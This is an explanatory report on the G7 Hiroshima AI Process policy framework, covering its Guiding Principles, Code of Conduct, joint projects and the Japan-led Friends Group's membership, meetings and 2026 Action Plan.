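# The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework and its Friends Group

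## What is the Comprehensive Policy Framework, and what are its four parts?

The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework (the Framework) is a package of voluntary guidance on advanced artificial intelligence. The digital ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) endorsed it on 1 December 2023. It has four parts: a report on generative AI, a set of Guiding Principles, a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and a list of joint projects. In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process, to extend it beyond the G7.

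The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its members take turns at the presidency, which Japan held in 2023 and Italy in 2024. The G7 cannot make law. Its agreements on AI matter partly because its members' laws apply to the companies based there, and most companies developing advanced AI have their headquarters in a G7 country, as the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

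Much of the groundwork came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that does research and sets standards for its members. In May 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, ten recommendations on trustworthy AI. *Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023), a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, dates the push for common international rules from then. The G7 ministers said that both the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct build on the OECD's text.

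### The sequence of 2023

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In their communiqué, quoted in a briefing by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025), they told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussing generative AI by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative on AI policy and research, were to help. The leaders suggested topics including governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation.

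The first results came in the G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023. The ministers welcomed a finished OECD report, listed ten draft principles for developers, and promised a code of conduct. They also outlined the four-part package they meant to complete by December.

The G7 leaders then issued a statement on 30 October 2023, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit. They welcomed the Code of Conduct and eleven Guiding Principles for organisations developing advanced AI, and told their ministers to finish the rest of the framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed the full framework at a video meeting on 1 December, and the leaders did so on 6 December.

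The OECD report, the eleven principles for developers, and the Code of Conduct existed by 30 October 2023. The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December added a version of the principles for all AI actors (everyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses an AI system), the project-based cooperation, and a work plan for the following year. Some accounts wrongly date the entire package to October.

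Seven months is quick for a negotiation among eight parties, and the ministers presented the speed as proof that democracies can act fast. But according to Malgieri and Kamath, the principles and the Code of Conduct drew on existing EU and US drafts.

### The OECD report

The OECD secretariat compiled its report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in July and August 2023, based on a questionnaire to G7 members. The report also gives a short overview of how generative AI had developed over time and across countries. Its stated purpose was to provide an early stocktaking to help the G7 agree on common priorities.

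According to testimony in the Canadian Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca, disinformation ranked first among the risks and privacy third, with copyright and the worsening of bias and discrimination also near the top. In their September statement, the ministers named transparency, fairness, security and safety as other shared concerns. The benefits they listed were productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare, and help with the climate crisis.

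The ranking does not support strong conclusions. The G7 has seven member countries plus the EU, so a single government's answer could move an item up or down the list. The survey also measured what governments were worried about in the first half of 2023, not how likely or severe each harm was. The ranking is more useful as a guide to what the negotiators cared about. The September draft had ten principles, none of them on data or intellectual property, and promised only to keep considering those subjects. By October, an eleventh principle covered both.

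### The Guiding Principles

Habuka and Socol de la Osa sort the principles into three groups: risk management, engagement with outsiders, and wider social aims. The table follows their grouping. Its last column draws on their summary of the Code of Conduct, which has the same eleven headings as the principles.

| Group | Principle for developers | Detail in the Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle | Varied testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) |
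| | 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Monitoring in proportion to risk; channels for outsiders to report flaws, such as bounties |
| | 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | Regular updates, and internal mechanisms to carry the policies out |
| | 6. Invest in security controls | Protection of model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets |
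| | 7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Tools that let users check whether content came from the organisation's own system |
| | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and take care over data inputs | Measures on data quality and harmful bias; privacy-preserving training |
| Engagement | 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Transparency reports covering safety, security and effects on society |
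| | 4. Share information and report incidents | Joint work with industry and academia on good practice |
| Social aims | 8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks | Named subjects, such as human rights and the protection of children |
| | 9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges | A link to the UN Sustainable Development Goals |
| | 10. Advance international technical standards | Standards for content authentication, security and public reporting |

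More than half of the listed principles concern a developer's own risk management. Between September and October, negotiators broadened some principles and narrowed others. They extended the first from precautions before deployment to precautions across the whole lifecycle, and added incident reporting to the fourth. They also added "where technically feasible" to the watermarking principle and dropped environmental risks from the research principle.

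The December version keeps all eleven principles but extends them to all AI actors, including people who use open-source systems. They apply "when and as relevant and appropriate", and in proportion to the system's risk and the actor's role. The ministers acknowledged that only developers can carry out some of them. For instance, a school that licenses a chatbot has no model weights to protect, but it can tell its pupils what the chatbot does poorly.

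The ministers added a twelfth principle to these: "Promote and contribute to trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI systems". Under it, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness, including awareness of how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. The ministers also encouraged AI actors to cooperate and share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

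The 11 principles and the 12 differ mainly in their audience. The extension to deployers and users is also fairly limited, because "relevant and appropriate" leaves each of them to decide which principles apply, and the twelfth principle has no matching action in the Code of Conduct, which remained a document for developers.

The G7 also did not define "advanced". Its texts refer to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably left the term loose on purpose, to allow for changes in the technology. As a result, a company near the boundary cannot tell from the text whether the Code of Conduct applies to it.

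### The Code of Conduct

The Code of Conduct turns the eleven principles for developers into more detailed recommended actions. In the December text, the principle matching Action 1 is a single sentence under which organisations take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment. Action 1 describes these measures. It recommends that developers combine internal testing with independent external testing, using methods such as red-teaming, and that they test in secure environments and at several points in the lifecycle, above all before release. It also recommends that they keep technical documentation up to date and make it possible to trace the datasets and decisions behind a system.

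Action 1 also lists risks for testers to consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and threats to democratic values and human rights. These cover a broader range than the risks at the top of the OECD survey.

Action 1 aims to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not say what makes a risk unreasonable or which test result should stop a release. Two companies could therefore both follow Action 1 in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model. When the OECD piloted a questionnaire on the Code of Conduct, it asked developers for their own definitions. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) includes an item on how each organisation defines and classifies different types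 of risk, with unreasonable risks as the example.

The Code of Conduct is voluntary. The G7 calls on developers to commit to it, and by December some had issued statements of support. Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that it can still have practical force because companies may follow it in anticipation of regulation, contracts can refer to it, and courts may consider it when deciding liability. Governments can also write its content into their own rules. Japan incorporated the principles into its AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, though those guidelines are also voluntary.

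### Project-based cooperation

The fourth part is the least developed. It names these activities:

- the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the OECD, GPAI, the UN's education and science agency UNESCO and other partners would test ideas for promoting trust and countering disinformation
- projects supported by a GPAI centre in Tokyo, which did not yet exist
- evaluation of two kinds of technology: mechanisms that let users trace where content came from, and labels that tell them AI produced it
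- a US-EU arrangement on AI research and computing for the public good
- a US-UK-Canada donor partnership on AI for development.

The last two originated outside the Framework. The United States and the EU signed their arrangement in January 2023, before the Hiroshima summit, and the donor partnership dates from the UK's summit in November. The ministers listed them as examples of work with partners beyond the G7.

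The Tokyo centre opened in 2024, the year GPAI partnered with the OECD. Content provenance and labelling became one of the seven headings in the questionnaire that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) announced for companies reporting on the Code of Conduct. It is harder to establish what the Global Challenge achieved. The ministers set no budget, deadline or measure of success for any of these projects, so there is little basis for judging them.

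### The work plan

The day before the December meeting, Malgieri and Kamath warned that many international AI initiatives might not be followed through, and that their worth could be judged only by their implementation. The ministers' work plan for 2024 was at least specific enough for others to check whether it was carried out.

Its first item was outreach to other governments to broaden support for the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. This led to the creation of the Friends Group five months later.

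The second line was to press developers to commit to the Code of Conduct and to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help keep them accountable. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers set about developing such tools for organisations that commit voluntarily (quoted in CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*), and they called on the OECD to do this work (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The result was the Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire that opened on 7 February 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*).

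A third line of work continued the joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. The ministers also planned a website with policy news from relevant countries and a list of the organisations that commit to the Code of Conduct. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) now runs a dedicated site that publishes the texts and lists the Friends Group's members.

Within about fourteen months, the G7 had done the outreach, monitoring and website work it had announced. The plan set no targets for how many governments or companies should sign up, and the monitoring ended up consisting of companies' reports on their own conduct.

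### What Habuka and Socol de la Osa found missing

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who support the package, have written the fullest critique of it. They compared the Code of Conduct with the rules and plans of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a large overlap. They concluded that the code could serve as a common reference point for regimes that differ widely in strictness, but they argue that it is not specific enough to guide practice.

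The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a text that grew out of EU and US drafts will resemble EU and US policy. Two of the comparisons are also out of date. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the American comparison that same month. The complaint about vagueness does not depend on these comparisons, and Action 1 supports it.

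They proposed a "2.0" version of the Code of Conduct. Some of what they wanted has since appeared, usually outside the Code of Conduct itself:

- **Standard formats for transparency reports.** The Reporting Framework supplies common headings. The pilot's questions on risk were open-ended, however, which makes answers hard to compare.
- **Clear formats for sharing incidents.** The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, listed in the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence* entry in its policy database. Countries can adapt it to their own laws.
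- **Guidance on governments' own use of AI.** A G7 toolkit for the public sector came out in October 2024. As described in Global Government Forum's *OECD launches G7 toolkit for 'safe, secure and trustworthy' AI*, it compares uses across member states and offers good practice. Habuka and Socol de la Osa had wanted something firmer, with a legal basis, oversight and redress when the state uses AI.

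The article is unlikely to have led to any of these. The OECD was already piloting its questionnaire in July 2024, and the journal accepted the article in the month the toolkit appeared.

Other proposals seem to have had no G7 follow-up. They include a shared glossary with criteria for what counts as an advanced system, a scheme that sorts systems by their potential for harm, and common processes for certification and repeated audits. They would also extend the Code of Conduct to companies that deploy AI and to users, and give people harmed by AI cheap and fast ways to seek redress, possibly with a shift in the burden of proof.

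Most of the proposals that progressed furthest are ones the OECD could carry out with a questionnaire or a guidance paper. Certification needs someone with the authority to refuse a certificate, and only legislatures or courts can shift a burden of proof. G7 members disagree about how much regulation of this kind they want. The EU has a binding AI Act, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have preferred lighter or sector-by-sector rules. The ministers acknowledged in December 2023 that approaches "may vary across G7 members".

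## What does a country commit to by joining the Friends Group?

A government that joins the Friends Group expresses support for the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan, which runs the group, has announced no legal duty, fee or reporting requirement for members. Members can attend meetings, exchange information and take part in voluntary projects.

### The launch in Paris

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the group with 49 countries and regions in Paris on 2 May 2024, at a side event to the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. The event lasted about 20 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Representatives of Mexico and Singapore praised the process and said they were willing to take an active part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined online and said he hoped countries of the Global South would participate.

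Kishida said that Japan and the members "will work to implement" the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). He repeated the promise to reporters that day (*Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida Regarding His Visit to France*, 2024). He did not explain on either occasion what a member government would have to do, or by when.

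The official definition is weaker. On its *Supporters* page, MIC defines the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support "the spirit" of the process, and a government can support the spirit of a text without carrying out any particular part of it. Kishida described the group in almost the same words in the launch speech, just before the promise to implement.

Japanese officials have since given different descriptions of what members endorse. In *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, a message from the current prime minister, Takaichi (2026) described the members as friends who "have endorsed the principles". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, on its *AI Diplomacy* page, credits them only with endorsing "the spirit", but adds that implementation of the principles and the code is expanding beyond the G7. Membership alone does not show this, since a government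 can join without implementing anything.

The official definition does not give the group power to make rules, but some news reports linked it to regulation. Nordot (2024) reported that Kishida had pledged to lead the making of global regulations through the new group, and Arab News Japan described the group's aim as regulating the use of AI.

### What the documents require

The public record on membership is thin:

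| Feature | What Japan has published |
|---|---|
| Founding text | No charter, only the one-sentence definition and Kishida's speech |
| Signature | None mentioned |
| Entry criterion | None beyond support for the spirit of the process |
| Fee | None mentioned for governments |
| Secretariat | No separate body; MIC does the work |
| National report | None required |
| Review of members | None |
| Exit procedure | None |

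MIC's *News & Updates* page announces each new member in a single line, such as the one for Kenya on 14 May 2024, with a link to the current list. MIC tends to publicise agreements it signs with other governments. In May 2023, for example, it issued a notice, *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation in the fields of Information and Communications* (2023), about an agreement with Egypt's communications ministry. Governments may still have exchanged letters that neither side published.

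The clearest statement about money is in MIC's March 2025 slides, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), which say that companies and organisations in the Partners' Community take on no financial or other obligations. They don't say this about governments in the Friends Group, but it would be odd if governments owed a fee that MIC had never mentioned.

MIC in effect acts as the secretariat. Its Office of AI Policy is the contact point for the group's meetings, and Yoichi Iida, then a special negotiator at the ministry, chaired the first one in February 2025. Iida still held the title of chair that November, when he presented *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (飯田, 2025) to a study group on internet governance.

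In practice, membership mostly involves discussion. A later set of MIC slides, *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), lists the group's activities as exchanging information on national AI policies and industries, sharing knowledge about the process, and holding discussions with companies and academics. Members presented their own AI policies at the first meeting, according to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. These presentations are the closest thing to national reports, but MIC has published no common format for them and no procedure for checking them.

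Attendance seems to be optional too. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) records that only 34 of the 66 members came to the March 2026 meeting, and that Brazil attended as an observer without joining.

One of MIC's stated aims for the first meeting was to get AI developers in each country to take part in the Reporting Framework, and so make the Code of Conduct more effective. A member government could help by publicising the questionnaire or encouraging its companies to answer it, but MIC has set no target for either.

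### Who the texts address

In the Code of Conduct, the G7 calls on organisations that develop advanced AI to follow a list of actions. The text, which MIC publishes, leaves governments free to choose how to implement them: "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches". A government that joins the Friends Group therefore neither binds its companies to the code nor promises to pass a law that would.

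The Guiding Principles for all AI actors apply to governments a little more directly. A tax office that uses an AI system to answer questions is an AI actor, so the principles on risk and digital literacy could apply to it. But the tax office, like any other AI actor, decides for itself which principles are relevant, and they would apply in the same way if its government had never joined the Friends Group.

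Each company decides for itself whether to commit to the Code of Conduct, and publishing a report on how it applies the code is a further step. When Indonesia joined the Friends Group in 2025, for instance, this did not commit any Indonesian company to anything.

Joining the Friends Group does not make a country's companies eligible to use the Reporting Framework. According to the later MIC slides, an organisation is eligible if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country, or a country that has declared adherence to the OECD AI Principles. A government that wants its companies to report may therefore have to take a separate step, such as declaring adherence to those principles.

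### How governments describe joining

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents membership as a continuation of existing policy, calling the package a "voluntary set of principles" consistent with Australia's approach to AI and with other global principles the country already supports. The benefit it mentions is that the group will help bring diverse Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

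The United Arab Emirates treated membership as an honour. According to Arab News Japan, Omar AlOlama, its minister of state for AI, wrote on X that Japan had announced the country's selection and that it was the only Arab member. The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024) also describes it as a selection. Japan's own announcements refer to countries participating or joining, and MIC has described no selection procedure. Japan may well have invited particular governments, but that differs from choosing among applicants against a standard.

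Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications dates the country's membership to May 2024. MIC's log lists Cambodia as joining on 6 September 2024, and the foreign ministry's list of founding members does not include it. There is no treaty or signed declaration to settle this small discrepancy. In its account of the March 2026 meeting, the Cambodian ministry also reported talks with Japan's communications minister about cooperation under a joint memorandum signed that January. Because the group has no terms of its own, the projects Cambodia and Japan have agreed to pursue are more likely to be in that memorandum.

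None of the three governments mentions a new law, budget or domestic duty that followed from joining.

### The Action Plan 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its Action Plan at the end of the March meeting, the most detailed account so far of what members intend to do. Members will work on the plan "on a voluntary basis". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the period as one year (*Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony*, 2026). The plan has two parts, one on AI governance and one on "social deployment", meaning the practical use of AI in the economy and public services.

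| Part | Activity | Lead governments | Other leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | Japan, Thailand | OECD |
| | Seminars and roundtables on governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt, Singapore | Ten, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft |
| | Information on governance, shared on websites | None | Ten, including Anthropic, KDDI and the UN Development Programme |
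| | Studies of how the process fits with other governance frameworks | Japan, Singapore | Fayston Preparatory School, South Korea |
| Social deployment | Use cases and policies, shared on websites and elsewhere | Japan | Eleven, including OpenAI, Salesforce and a network of GPAI centres |
| | AI Academy courses for members | Japan | World Bank |
| | Programmes for young people with AI skills | None | Japan's aid agency JICA, the Asian Productivity Organization, Microsoft and the GPAI centres |

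Only four of the 66 members lead any of the plan's seven activities. MIC co-leads five of them, and no government other than Japan's leads any of the work on deployment. Most of the other leads are companies and international bodies. Other members may attend the seminars or send officials on the courses, but the plan assigns them no tasks.

MIC says the plan grew out of the meeting's two days of discussion. Much of it must have existed earlier, because MIC's one-page summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, was written before the closing ceremony and already lists the leads for each activity. Preparing a plan in advance is normal for a diplomatic meeting, but it suggests that the leads were mainly those who had offered something beforehand.

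An annex describes 20 of the contributions, which vary a lot in how specific they are. Singapore's media and technology regulator plans to compare the Code of Conduct with an AI guide from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. It also plans a workshop on chatbot performance and safety and a session on the risks of AI agents. Thailand's foreign ministry will co-host a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit and gather comments from Southeast Asia. SaferAI, a European non-profit, promised a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI in the first half of 2026, and Adobe proposed a seminar on content provenance in the second half. An outsider could check whether these events took place.

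Other entries describe work that was already under way. Anthropic lists its existing transparency site, economic index and safety policy. Autodesk, a design software company, lists more than 40 transparency cards it has already published, and the telecoms company KDDI lists its existing website on AI security. The UN Development Programme includes a plan to mobilise $10 billion and unlock 40 million jobs by 2035, which is far larger than anything else in the document and extends eight years beyond the period the document covers. Collecting such work in one place may help officials find it, but the Friends Group doesn't deserve credit for all of it.

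### Egypt as an example

Egypt joined between the February 2025 meeting and the end of that October. MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) reported this in a sentence that also covered Malaysia and Indonesia. MIC did not mention any undertaking by Egypt, or any change in Egyptian law or policy as a condition.

Egypt and Japan were already cooperating under the May 2023 memorandum between their communications ministries, which covers areas such as digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. In 2025 the two ministers met in Tokyo to review its progress, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt, Japan discuss ICT cooperation, AI strategy alignment*. They also discussed aligning their AI work with Egypt's national AI strategy for 2025–2030, including its plans for governance and training. Neither the memorandum nor the strategy depended on the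 Friends Group.

Egypt then offered to help lead the seminars and roundtables in the Action Plan, alongside MIC, Singapore's regulator and ten other organisations. The plan gives no topic, date or audience for an Egyptian event because Egypt has no entry in the annex, nor do MIC, the OECD and the World Bank. Egypt still did more than most members, since 62 of them lead nothing.

### Are voluntary commitments enough?

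Two other steps that governments can take on AI are more demanding. A country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles accepts a specific text that is not legally binding, but half of its ten recommendations concern what governments themselves should do. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. They must keep the use of AI consistent with those values and adopt measures to assess and reduce risks. By late 2025, 16 countries and the EU had signed, according to the MIC slides, but signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty. Switzerland, also a Friends Group member, signed in March 2025, as CADE reported in *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and its government has since had to consider how to carry out the convention at home, work that joining the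 Friends Group does not require.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US non-profit, objects to relying on commitments this light. In a statement to the G7 in June 2025, it welcomed the Hiroshima AI Process as "critical progress" but argued that "Voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. It also wanted bans on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that evade human control. CAIDP still belongs to the Partners' Community and co-leads three activities in the Action Plan.

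The usual reply is that a light commitment allows countries with very different laws to take part. G7 ministers accepted in 2023 that members could use different policy instruments to reach the same goal. MIC's December 2023 slides, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), summarise the ministers' April position as being that governance frameworks differ between countries and need to be made to work together. A binding text would have had to settle disagreements that remained within the G7 itself, and would probably have attracted fewer governments.

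Takemi, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government, offers a more ambitious defence in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, arguing that cooperation on AI was "cultivated rather than declared". On this view, the questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices, which a summit declaration alone would rarely have done.

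Takemi's evidence is better for the companies that answered the questionnaire than for the governments in the Friends Group, most of which have published nothing comparable under the process. Neither defence really answers CAIDP's criticism. Wide participation may make later agreement easier, but a person whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan gains no right of appeal when their government joins the group. That right would have to come from a domestic law or a binding treaty. A government can adopt either while remaining a member, as Switzerland is trying to do, so joining a broad voluntary group does not by itself rule out enforceable rights. It is harder to tell whether membership makes governments more likely to legislate or gives them an easy substitute for doing so.

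## Which countries have joined, and which have not?

The Friends Group had 70 members in August 2026, consisting of 69 countries and the European Union. Every OECD country and every EU member state had joined by the end of 2025, along with most of Southeast Asia. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not joined by February 2026.

### Growth since May 2024

The group started with 49 countries and regions, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted when Australia joined. The totals below include the EU.

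| Date | Members | Joined since the previous row | Members outside both the OECD and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | (launch) | 7 |
| February 2025 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam | 12 |
| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt | 15 |
| November 2025 | 59 | Switzerland | 15 |
| February 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru | 18 |
| March 2026 | 66 | Four countries | 22 |
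| August 2026 | 70 | Four countries | 26 |

The names for 2024 come from MIC's news log, and the later names come from its October 2025 notice and its slides of December 2025 and February 2026. The August total comes from a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which cites MIC's list. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications puts the March figure at 66 plus the EU, but MIC includes the EU in the 66.

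Neither MIC's account of the March meeting nor 春夏冬 names the eight countries that joined after mid-February 2026. Kazakhstan is probably one of them. Its ambassador in Tokyo met Japan's communications minister to discuss the country's participation in the group's activities, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process*. Some of the others may also be Central Asian, because Japan launched an AI partnership with all five Central Asian countries in December 2025, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists stronger cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process among the partnership's aims.

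Growth has sped up, with the group gaining ten members in the eighteen months to November 2025 and eleven in the nine months after that. Seven of those eleven joined before the Tokyo meeting in mid-March, so the meeting may have prompted some governments to join. In May 2026, G7 ministers welcomed further expansion to developing countries.

### Who the members are

The October 2025 list had 57 countries, plus the EU. Of the countries, 37 belonged to the OECD. Another five (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania) were in the EU but not the OECD. The remaining 15 were in neither: Argentina, Brunei, Cambodia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

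Switzerland, the last OECD country outside the group, joined in November. Every country that joined after that was outside both the OECD and the EU. If no government has left, the 69 countries in the group in August 2026 were therefore the 43 OECD and EU countries plus 26 others.

Kishida launched the group at an OECD meeting, and most of its first members were OECD countries. Of the 48 countries that founded it alongside the EU, only seven were outside both the OECD and the EU: Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 21 countries that have joined since, all but Israel and Switzerland are outside both. The share of member countries outside both has risen from about one in seven to more than one in three.

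By region, the 61 countries in the group in February 2026 divide as follows:

| Region | Countries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | All 27 EU members, Iceland, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Southeast Asia | 9 | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| Latin America | 6 | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru |
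| Middle East and North Africa | 4 | Egypt, Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| East and South Asia | 3 | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal |
| North America | 2 | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | 2 | Australia, New Zealand |

European countries still made up more than half of the group. The group has spread furthest beyond its original base in Southeast Asia. Laos, Singapore and Thailand were the region's only founding members, but six more of its governments had joined by February 2026, leaving out only Myanmar and Timor-Leste. These nine countries have little in common politically. Laos and Viet Nam are one-party states and Brunei is an absolute monarchy, so supporters do not have to be democracies, even though G7 ministers presented the process in 2023 as proof of what democracies can do.

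Japan has courted Southeast Asia in other ways. It launched an AI initiative with ASEAN in October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the week of the March 2026 meeting, the ministry brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan to visit AI companies and meet policymakers (*Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South*, 2026). All six Southeast Asian countries were already members. This attention may help explain why so many governments in the region have joined.

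Africa is much less well represented. Kenya and Nigeria joined within a month of the launch, but no other sub-Saharan country did until Senegal, more than a year later. With Egypt, that made four of Africa's 54 countries. Japan announced help with AI training and governance for Africa at a development conference in August 2025, and some of the eight later members could be African.

### The notable absentees

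Of the 19 countries in the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, 14 belonged to the Friends Group in February 2026. The other five were Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Brazil had still not joined in March, when it attended the Tokyo meeting as the only observer. Most of the members that joined after February are unidentified, so Saudi Arabia or South Africa could be among them. China and Russia are less likely to be, because either one joining would have been big news.

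MIC has not explained any of these absences in its announcements. The wording of the Hiroshima process's aims is unlikely to be the obstacle for China. In March 2024, China and all the G7 countries co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase Japan uses for those aims.

China has since set up its own body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote international cooperation and governance. The founders include Brazil, Russia, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia signed, according to Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026), but India did not.

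At least five Friends Group members (Serbia and those four Southeast Asian countries) therefore belong to both. This suggests that governments do not see the two as rivals, or at least see little disadvantage in joining both. The overlap also means that Brazil's signature in Shanghai does not explain why it has stayed out of the Friends Group. Brazil is clearly in contact with the process, since it has sent an observer and accepted a place on Japan's programme for officials.

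In Africa, Japan compares less well with China. The Friends Group had four African members after 21 months, while China's organisation started with ten.

### The two meetings in Tokyo

Attendance at the group's two in-person meetings is a better guide to how many governments take part in the process than membership, which shows only how many support it. Attendance fell between the first meeting and the second, while membership grew.

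| | 27–28 February 2025 | 15–16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 55 | 66 |
| Members attending | About 40 | 34 |
| Level of officials | Mostly directors-general | Ministers from nine countries, and officials |
| Partner organisations | 13 gave remarks | 32 of 38 attended |
| Main result | Launch of the Partners' Community | Action Plan 2026 |

The first meeting was largely introductory. On the first day, participants heard from the University of Tokyo's Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, and from the OECD, the World Bank and Japan's aid agency JICA. They also visited the technology company NEC and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute. On the second day, members presented their policies, and participants discussed risks, opportunities and global governance. MIC also intended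 the meeting to train officials from developing countries.

According to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's Tokyo centre, said in the closing speech that voluntary involvement without legal obligations set the group apart from the many other international frameworks. MIC reported that members reaffirmed the importance of working together and expressed stronger support for Japan's leadership. This is the host's own assessment, and MIC's accounts mention no joint text from the meeting.

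The second meeting was more ambitious. Takaichi had announced it as a ministerial meeting in a video message to the AI summit in India, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it, and 190 people took part. The ministers of Malaysia and Cambodia gave keynote speeches. On the second day, the participants split into four rooms for about three hours of discussion on governance and the practical use of AI. The World Bank announced its AI Academy, and the meeting closed with the Action Plan.

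MIC recorded "ministerial-level participation" from Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. The list seems to include deputies, since Norway's speaker was a state secretary, a post below minister. Four of the nine countries were Southeast Asian. Japan was the only G7 country to take part at that level, although the G7 started the process.

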